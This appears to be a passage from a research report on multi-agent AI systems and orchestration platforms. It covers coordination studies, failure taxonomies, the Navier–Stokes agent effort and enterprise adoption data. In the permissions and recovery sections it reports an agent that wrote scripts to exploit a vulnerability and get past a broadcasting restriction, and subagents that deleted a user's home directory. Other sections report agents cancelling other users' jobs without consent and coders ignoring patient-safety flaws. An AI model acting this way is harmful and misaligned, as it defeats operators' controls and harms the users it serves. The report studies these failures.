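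| Pattern | What the agents pass on | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with subagents | A written assignment, then a short result | Most of what the coordinator and each subagent saw; subagents don't know what the others decided |
| Pipeline | Each agent's finished output | The doubts and evidence behind it |
| Independent attempts with selection | Finished attempts, which go to a checker | Anything useful in the rejected attempts |
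| Peers in discussion | Messages to one another | Detail left out of the messages, and sometimes a correct minority view |

Every pattern except independent attempts relies on one agent understanding another's message. A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), lists four ways this goes wrong: missing data, a reference the two agents understand differently, a corrupted message, and a request the receiving agent can't carry out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents estimating probabilities. In one pipeline, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a group of agents that criticised each other's work, a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problems are.

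Independent attempts avoid these problems but need a good way to check the results. In the billing example, tests can identify a working repair, but no program can choose the best of five courier recommendations.

Identical agents can also hinder each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, which gave the agents a way to choose differently, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, but not those running on Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition.

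### Anthropic and Cognition in 2025

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) that parallel agents were too fragile for serious products. The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported large gains from a coordinator with parallel subagents.

Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A coordinator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves incorrectly. Giving both subagents the original request helps only a little, because important details may be in the coordinator's earlier conversation or the results of its tool calls. Even if the subagents get the full history, neither has access to the other's work in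 progress, so the bird and the background may still have different styles. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and parallel agents make them differently. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the job in order, with a second model to compress its history if the job is very long.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while a single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

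Agents can research the boards of different companies separately, but a game's bird and background have to match. Anthropic drew the same distinction, saying that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit and that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Yan noted that Claude Code used subagents to answer questions, not to write code. Despite the contrasting titles of their articles, the two companies therefore agreed in 2025 that subagents were useful when they only read and risky when they wrote parts of the same product.

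Anthropic's subagents had communication problems too. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries.

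The 90.2% gain is not evidence that a team makes better use of the same amount of computing, because a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reported that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It did not report how well a single agent would do with as many tokens as a team.

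By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents in its own products. Yan (2026) reports success in *Multi-Agents* with designs in which one agent writes and others advise it. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's history, which partly reverses Yan's earlier rule about sharing everything. Without that history, the reviewer doesn't inherit the coding agent's assumptions, and its context window isn't full of hours of old work.

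Cognition also lets a managing agent divide a large project among several Devins, though managing agents tend to give overly detailed instructions with little context about the code. Yan still considers free-form swarms of negotiating agents mostly a distraction. These reports come from the company that sells the product and include no controlled comparison.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

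Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, giving single agents and teams the same tools and prompts. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as peers, and some combined the two. In a fourth design, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them, so that design doesn't test choosing the best of several independent attempts.

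The table gives average success rates for the single agents, and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench: office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
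| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft: making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The PlanCraft tasks had no comparable parts to divide among agents. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

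Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, but the coordination overhead remains. This was their most statistically robust finding, but it's only a rough guide. Peer teams improved results on WorkBench, where a single agent scored 63%, and teams with a coordinator worsened them on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34%. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

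If the 45% pattern holds for newer models, better agents will need less help from other agents on today's tasks. Teams may still be useful, because people will also give the better agents harder tasks, on which a single agent will again often fail.

**Equal computing budgets.** Kim and colleagues meant to give teams and single agents the same amount of computing, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. They tested whether splitting a fixed amount of computing among agents helps, while Anthropic tested whether using more computing through a team helps.

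However, the paper's figures don't fully agree with its stated design. It reports that all systems had matching token budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But it also reports that teams with a coordinator had almost the same success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on planning look even worse, and the extra tokens may account for part of their gain on finance.

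The newest models in the main experiments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. A 2026 study by Xu and colleagues had a similar result, with a single agent often matching a workflow of several agents running on the same model.

**Team size.** Larger teams need disproportionately more discussion. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of reasoning turns used by a team of n agents:

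turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, against a measured 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building web applications at about eight. But it measures efficiency in tokens per agent, and total tokens rose with every agent added, so a team of eight is not necessarily the cheapest.

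### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined why teams of agents often gained little over single agents. They studied 150 records of agent runs closely, defined 14 kinds of failure, and applied the list to more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human annotators agreed well on how to classify the failures.

| Group of failures | Share of failures | Example |
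|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the output properly |

A single agent can also disobey a specification or skip a check, so only the failures between agents, about a third of the total, are specific to teams. The shares don't show how often teams fail, or whether one agent would have avoided the same mistakes. The fixes that Cemri and colleagues tried improved results by at most 15.6%, so rewriting a few instructions did not remove the problem. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old. Current models probably fail less often, and the share of each type of failure is probably different.

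### Diffusion of responsibility

Newer models can still overlook a problem that no particular agent is responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders. The study used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

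average cost = (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the experiment measured how the agents traded one against the other. A low safety score therefore doesn't mean that the agents were incompetent.

Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The pattern differed in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so the results don't show that more capable models make worse teams.

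A language model then read the records of each run to check whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Each coder had one module to write, and coders who noticed a problem elsewhere often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

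Across the five models, the single agent led by 24.1 points on the sepsis task. Its lead fell to 3.9 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled statistically for testing, discovery and fixing, so these behaviours explain 84% of the gap. This explanation is less secure than it looks, because the model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

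Several obvious remedies didn't reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't close it, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not on the news task.

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought the teams' sepsis results back into the single agent's range. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Like a single agent, the safety lead can see the whole program and is allowed to fix any part of it. The document seems to work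 differently. It made the agents' individual decisions more cautious but didn't make them test more.

In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect with Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### Agents that work for different people

The coders in those experiments shared a goal, but agents that belong to different people may not. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents hold private information for separate users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several people shared a limited resource. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The figures below are for Claude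 Opus 5.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A leader told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents the priority order and which change to drop |
| Full clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled | 70.5% | Orders to book a same-day visit before ending the call |
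| Group meal order or booking | Honoured a special request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages |

Agents in larger groups often did less work each. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of individual users.

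Communication channels alone did not solve the problem. In the group orders, agents almost always sent the special request to the agent making the purchase, but the message reached that agent's context before payment in only 47% to 67% of runs. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without private messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes and the calendar.

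With the right instructions, the clinic agents handled 95.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The gap may overstate the team's advantage, because the single agent's result appears to come from runs without the extra instructions. No remedy worked everywhere. Having a leader greatly improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a leader place the group order did no better than running the same agents again.

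The single agent did better than the messaging teams without using a larger budget. Running the teams once through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 took about 3.4 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion for all the other set-ups combined. However, sharing one agent isn't always an option, because people may not want to share their information or may use agents from different companies.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

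The largest known team effort by AI agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. It shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

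OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. Different groups worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try varied approaches. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them with other groups, including the one that found the proof.

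People made important decisions during the work. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

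The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have worked mostly alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At $50 per million tokens, the price Willison used for GPT-6 Astra's output, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, but the agents used a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown.

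This is strong evidence that a very large number of agents can work productively on one problem when a program can check the answer. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. With such a check, one success is enough, and thousands of failed attempts waste only money. Yan similarly points out that earlier demonstrations, in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler, had simple tests of success, which most software lacks.

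The result doesn't show how much the agents' coordination contributed. If each of 10,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the proof alone, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, even if they never exchanged a message. The real agents did share ideas, and the proof may have needed many of them, but the final count of agents isn't enough to tell whether the proof came from coordination or from many separate attempts.

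OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model partway through the 88 hours, and the Euler solution gave the agents a head start. The company had begun after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, which may have made success seem more likely. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to that of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, although OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public.

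To measure what coordination added, OpenAI would have to run the same model with the same number of tokens and starting material, but stop the agents from exchanging messages. It would also have to repeat the experiment on several problems, since one success or failure could be luck. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison or any result for a single agent or a smaller team on Navier–Stokes.

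## How mature are orchestration platforms in practice?

Orchestration platforms are mature enough for agents that do narrow jobs under human supervision, and companies in many industries use them that way. They are much less ready for agents that work unattended. The table gives a judgment, as of December 2026, on each of five tests that a buyer might apply to any software that runs important work.

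| Test | What a mature platform would offer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable interfaces | Programs built on it keep working for years | Improving, but stable versions are new and model updates can still change an agent's behaviour |
| Recovery from failure | An interrupted job resumes without losing or repeating work | Partial: the methods exist, but customers often have to complete them |
| Measurable quality | A team can tell whether a change made its agent better or worse | Weak: most teams rely on people to check results |
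| Security and permissions | Limits that hold even when an agent tries to get round them | Good for narrow jobs, poor for agents with wide access |
| Sustained production use | Many companies depend on it and have measured the results | Common with supervision and rare without it, with few measured results |

### Four kinds of product

| Kind | Examples | What it supplies | What the customer still needs |
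|---|---|---|---|
| Code framework | LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit | Ready-made code for loops, graphs and tool calls | The application, and somewhere to run it |
| AI company's own harness | Claude Code, Codex | A finished agent, mainly for programming | Good tests and sensible permissions |
| Cloud runtime | Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Servers, identities, isolated workspaces and monitoring | The agent's logic, and checks on its results |
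| Business suite | Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio | Tools for building agents around a company's existing records and software | Clean records and clear rules |

These products overlap, and customers often combine them. A company might write an agent with LangGraph and run it on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft sells a framework, a runtime and a suite, which have matured at different rates. When its framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026, the memory feature and the hosted agents in Foundry were still in preview, according to Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026).

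### Frameworks and models that keep changing

Microsoft's recent releases show how quickly a company can replace its own framework. In January 2025 it released version 0.4 of AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents. That October it previewed Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft product. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft would continue to provide bug fixes and security patches for the two older products but would not invest in new features, and that it advised customers to plan their move.

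Microsoft (2026) declared the new framework's interface stable in a release candidate on 19 February, and promised long-term support with version 1.0. A team that adopted AutoGen 0.4 on release had about nine months before Microsoft told it to prepare to migrate, then waited another six for a finished replacement. Its programs kept working, but it had to choose between rewriting them and staying on a product with no future. The promise of stability is only eight months old, so it is too early to tell whether Microsoft will keep it.

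OpenAI made a similar change in March 2025, when it replaced Swarm, an experimental framework released five months earlier, with its Agents SDK. Two companies can't represent the whole market. The shared protocols have also become more predictable, since MCP now requires a year's notice before a feature is removed.

Even a stable framework would not guarantee a stable agent, because the underlying model also changes. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents, then surveyed 80 more. They call the problem "change nothing, change everything", because a model provider's update can alter how an agent plans and uses tools even when its developers have changed nothing. The update can also turn old workarounds into a hindrance.

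### Recovering from failure

The techniques for recovering from a crash are well established, so a platform's maturity here depends on how much of the work it leaves to the customer. LangGraph can save a checkpoint after each step, but the developer still has to prevent duplicate actions. Microsoft's main recovery features were still in preview in October.

Checkpoints also cannot undo damage. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a coding agent that started several thousand subagents, which overflowed their context windows, lost their instructions, and deleted the user's home directory. Even a perfect record of the agent's progress would not have restored the files. The user needed a backup to recover them, or a permission system to block the deletion.

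### How companies build agents

The most detailed evidence on agents in daily use comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilots. Every survey question was optional, so some of the best-known results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

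| Subject | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before a person intervenes | At most ten for 68% of agents, fewer than five for 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Ways of checking results | People 74%, a language model 52%, fixed rules 42% | 31 survey answers, several choices allowed |
| Main users | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% | 67 survey answers |
| Acceptable response time | Minutes or longer for 66% | 53 survey answers |
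| Control flow | 16 of 20 follow a workflow that developers set in advance | Interviews |
| Model | 17 of 20 use closed models; 14 of 20 do no extra training | Interviews |
| Test tasks with expected answers | 15 of 20 have none | Interviews |

Ten steps is far fewer than the hundreds of tool calls a coding agent can make. The small billing repair described earlier took six. One agent in the study prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where automated checks tested the work before release.

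The interviewed teams chose these limits, citing the difficulty of the problems, the unpredictability of agents' plans and the delay that extra steps cause. The ten-step figure therefore doesn't show how many steps agents can complete. Commercial agents are modest compared with week-long test tasks partly because companies decline to use abilities they can't supervise. The agents may still be worth having, since several teams said that theirs finished in minutes what took people ten times as long.

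Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own orchestration code instead of using a framework. They wanted to connect it closely to their own systems, they found the basic loop easy to write, or company policy banned outside software. Two had started with a framework such as CrewAI and left it. In the wider survey, 61% did use a framework, most often LangChain's products. The share is much lower among ordinary software companies. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from customers' running systems instead of a questionnaire, found that 18% of organisations used a framework in early 2026, up from 9% a year before, according to Claw Times.

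Pan and colleagues' percentages are less exact than they look. The 74% who rely on human checking are 23 people out of 31, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The team instead recruited at agent conferences, through an online course and through professional networks, and studied only systems that had reached users. The results therefore describe how working agents are built but can't be used to estimate how many others failed.

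The interviewed teams also used models that are now out of date, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so companies may well allow today's agents longer runs. Lyu and colleagues' interviews, from February to May 2026, include an example of an agent that worked on its own for nearly an hour. But their study covered programming agents, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so we can't tell from it whether insurers and banks have loosened their limits.

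### Can teams measure quality?

A programming agent's work can be compiled and tested, but the team behind the insurance agent learns of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost, which may be weeks later. Pan and colleagues give this as the main reason teams rely heavily on human checkers. It is a problem for orchestration platforms as well as for models, because even a complete record of an agent's steps does not show whether the result was right.

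Small companies have even less evidence of how well their products work. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Three had a structured set of test cases with automated scoring, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product.

Automated testing has not solved the problem for programmers either. Eighteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was good. Existing tests may reject a better solution than the one their author had in mind, and they are a poor measure of whether code will be easy to maintain. Scores also vary between identical runs, and one interviewee said that running such tests even once after every change would cost too much.

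Some teams now evaluate agents by their results in use. One organisation in a regulated industry pairs each agent with a second agent that tracks whether staff adopt the first agent's work and whether it prevents defects. About 70% of the survey respondents rated this kind of approach effective, but the study did not test whether such monitoring catches more errors.

### Permissions that an agent cannot argue with

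Companies have mostly made agents safe by restricting what they can do. Pan and colleagues describe one agent that investigates faults in running systems and writes reports but cannot change anything, and others whose changes must first pass fixed checks in a separate environment. Some agents have only the access rights of the employee using them. These restrictions require no advance in AI, and they matter because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. They also make agents better suited to assisting employees than to replacing them.

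Weak limits fail when agents have broader access. In a production system described to Lyu and colleagues, an agent met a restriction on broadcasting messages, spent almost an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got past the restriction. Developers knew about such risks, but some were reluctant to add safeguards that might slow an agent down. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. Four in five survey respondents thought it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, restricting access and requiring human approval.

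Platforms already support all of these controls, so the shortfall comes partly from how customers use them. It is also partly technical, because MCP still has no standard way to recognise an agent acting while its user is away.

### Documented deployments

*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviews agents at banks, utilities, manufacturers and other organisations, mostly outside the technology industry. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from suppliers or the companies themselves. The table separates what the agents do from any reported measurements.

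| Organisation | What the agents do | Reported figure | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS Bank | Chains of 70 to 80 agents help prepare credit memos; people do the final analysis | None on results | Google, the supplier |
| Duke Energy | Coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid; engineers review the results and decide | None on results | Amazon, the supplier |
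| Trane Technologies | Answer technicians' questions using live data from heating and cooling equipment | A 20-minute diagnosis took about 20 seconds | Amazon, the supplier |
| MRH Trowe (financial services) | Various jobs on a shared internal platform | About 400 staff gained access in the first month, at roughly $14 each | Amazon, the supplier |
| AGCO (farm machinery) | Various jobs, with about 2,000 staff in a community of agent builders | Several hundred agents in production | Microsoft, the supplier |
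| Lyft | Handle customer-support issues; people take over cases of fraud or safety | None on results | An interview with two people at Lyft |

Only Trane's figure compares work with and without the agent. It comes from an internal benchmark and measures speed, so a buyer would still need to know how often the agent's diagnoses were correct. The figures for MRH Trowe and AGCO measure access and activity. The DBS and Duke cases are good evidence that large, cautious organisations trust agents with part of a serious job, but they don't show that credit decisions or grid plans have improved.

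The DBS system also shows that a product can contain many agents and still give them little independence. Dozens of specialised agents contribute to a memo, but a person remains responsible for the analysis. Despite the preference for fixed workflows, Lyft's team restricts which cases its agents may settle without prescribing every step they take.

Several of these projects depended on work that began long before the agent. Tottenham Hotspur, the football club, spent about two years combining customer records and replacing old systems before it launched a support agent on Agentforce. The Dutch retailer HEMA built its assistant on a catalogue of internal services it had maintained for years. In a Gartner (2026) survey of IT managers, 38% of those with failed AI projects blamed poor or scarce data. They most often saw failures in automatic repair and agent-led workflow management, both of which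 involve acting on complicated systems without a person in between.

Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing-technology managers who were testing or using agents that year thought ready-made agents fell short of the business performance the suppliers had promised.

### How many companies use agents?

Published estimates range from about a fifth of organisations to more than half. The highest comes from *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey, and Lenovo commissioned a third survey from the research firm IDC. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, is a useful check on all three because its sample represents American businesses as a whole.

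| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | More than 1,300 professionals, around the end of 2025 | 57% have agents in production |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, May–June 2026 | 40% are scaling up agents in at least one part of the business |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller organisations, May–June 2026 | 22% are doing so |
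| Lenovo | 3,120 business and IT managers, September–October 2025 | 21% report significant use of agents |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Representative sample of US firms, November 2025–January 2026 | 18% use AI of any kind in a business function |

LangChain's figure of 57% running agents describes people already interested in building them. It can't hold for American firms as a whole, because only 18% of them use any AI, according to the Census figure. That figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it understates AI use among large employers. Weighted by number of employees, it rises to 32%.

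McKinsey's survey gives the best evidence of a trend, because McKinsey asked a similar question a year earlier. The share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. But an organisation counts even if only one department is scaling them up. Across all respondents, the share scaling up agents was no more than 12% in any one function, and it was 10% in software engineering, where agents perform best.

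Use has also spread faster than financial results. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any improvement in operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. The profit question covers all AI, not just agents, but the result suggests that growing deployment is weak evidence of growing value.

Most of this use is supervised. In a mid-2025 survey of 360 managers of business software (Gartner, 2025), 75% were at least piloting some form of agent, but only 15% were considering one that worked without human oversight. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* similarly reports that three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have anything beyond an elaborate chatbot in meaningful production.

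### Do 40%, 88% or 95% of projects fail?

Sceptics of agents often quote three failure rates. None of them is a measurement of how many agent projects fail.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The announcement doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at this figure. It cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested (19% said significantly and 42% said conservatively), but the poll included no question about cancelling projects.

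The forecast may still come true. Gartner's analysts thought that hype was driving most projects at the time and that many did not need an agent. They estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. However, a high cancellation rate would not by itself show that the technology had failed. For example, a company that tries five cheap prototypes and keeps the best three has cancelled 40% of its projects, but it may be very happy with the result.

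The claim that "88% never reach production" comes from a chart in Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025*, which shows 41 AI proofs of concept and 5 production launches, leaving 36 (88%) that had not launched. The data are from a 2024 IDC survey and cover all kinds of AI, at a time when few companies had agents to test. The 36 would include any trials still running. The same document reports that nearly all the organisations using AI said it had met or exceeded their expectations, which is hard to reconcile with an 88% failure rate.

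SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* gives the ratio as 4 launches from 33 trials, which also means that 88% did not launch. Lorica reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI trials had never reached wide use, but that figure covers one company and is unrelated to IDC's survey.

The 88% figure is also out of date. In the next edition of Lenovo's study, 46% of proofs of concept had reached production, up from 12% about a year earlier. ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid* quotes an IDC research director who treats the rise as real progress. Some of it probably is, but the jump is so large that differences in the samples or the questions may explain part of it.

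The claim that "95% of pilots fail" comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. *The GenAI Divide* reports that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one.

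The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate on the report's own numbers is:

5% ÷ 20% = 25%

So three-quarters of the organisations that tried such a tool had not succeeded with it, a poor result but a very different one. The report's definition of success was also demanding and subjective, because users or executives had to say that the tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A modestly useful tool would not qualify, nor would a pilot started the month before. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it means about three of them.

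Challapally and colleagues call these figures only "directionally accurate", but their summary makes the much bolder claim that 95% of organisations get zero return. Fortune (2025) helped to spread the number, but reported it as 5% of pilots achieving rapid revenue growth and the rest stalling. General-purpose chatbots did far better in the same research, where 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use. Some agents would count as task-specific tools, but the study did not report on agents separately.

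Suppliers' surveys err in the other direction. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which surveyed some 500 technical leaders, says that eight in ten organisations believe agents have already produced a measurable return. Many of those leaders had presumably chosen the agents themselves. To find the real failure rate, researchers would have to list agent projects as they begin, agree on what counts as success, and follow every project, including those that companies would rather not discuss.

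## What is driving improvement, and what could slow it?

The models behind agents have been improving faster since late 2024, and the best-documented cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Pretraining has also sped up since early 2026, at least at OpenAI. METR thinks AI now does enough of Anthropic's research to explain most of why the company's pace has roughly doubled. Some of these gains may be one-off, and the evidence for all of them is much stronger on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgment.

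### Reinforcement learning

Where a program can score the answers, as in mathematics and coding, more reinforcement learning mainly requires more computing power. Judgment tasks have no such program, so adding computing power improves agents' coding much more directly than their judgment.

The timing of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the progress best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises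 by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for others.

The fourth measure, from the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score this test too, so checkable answers are evidently not enough to produce acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these restrictions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

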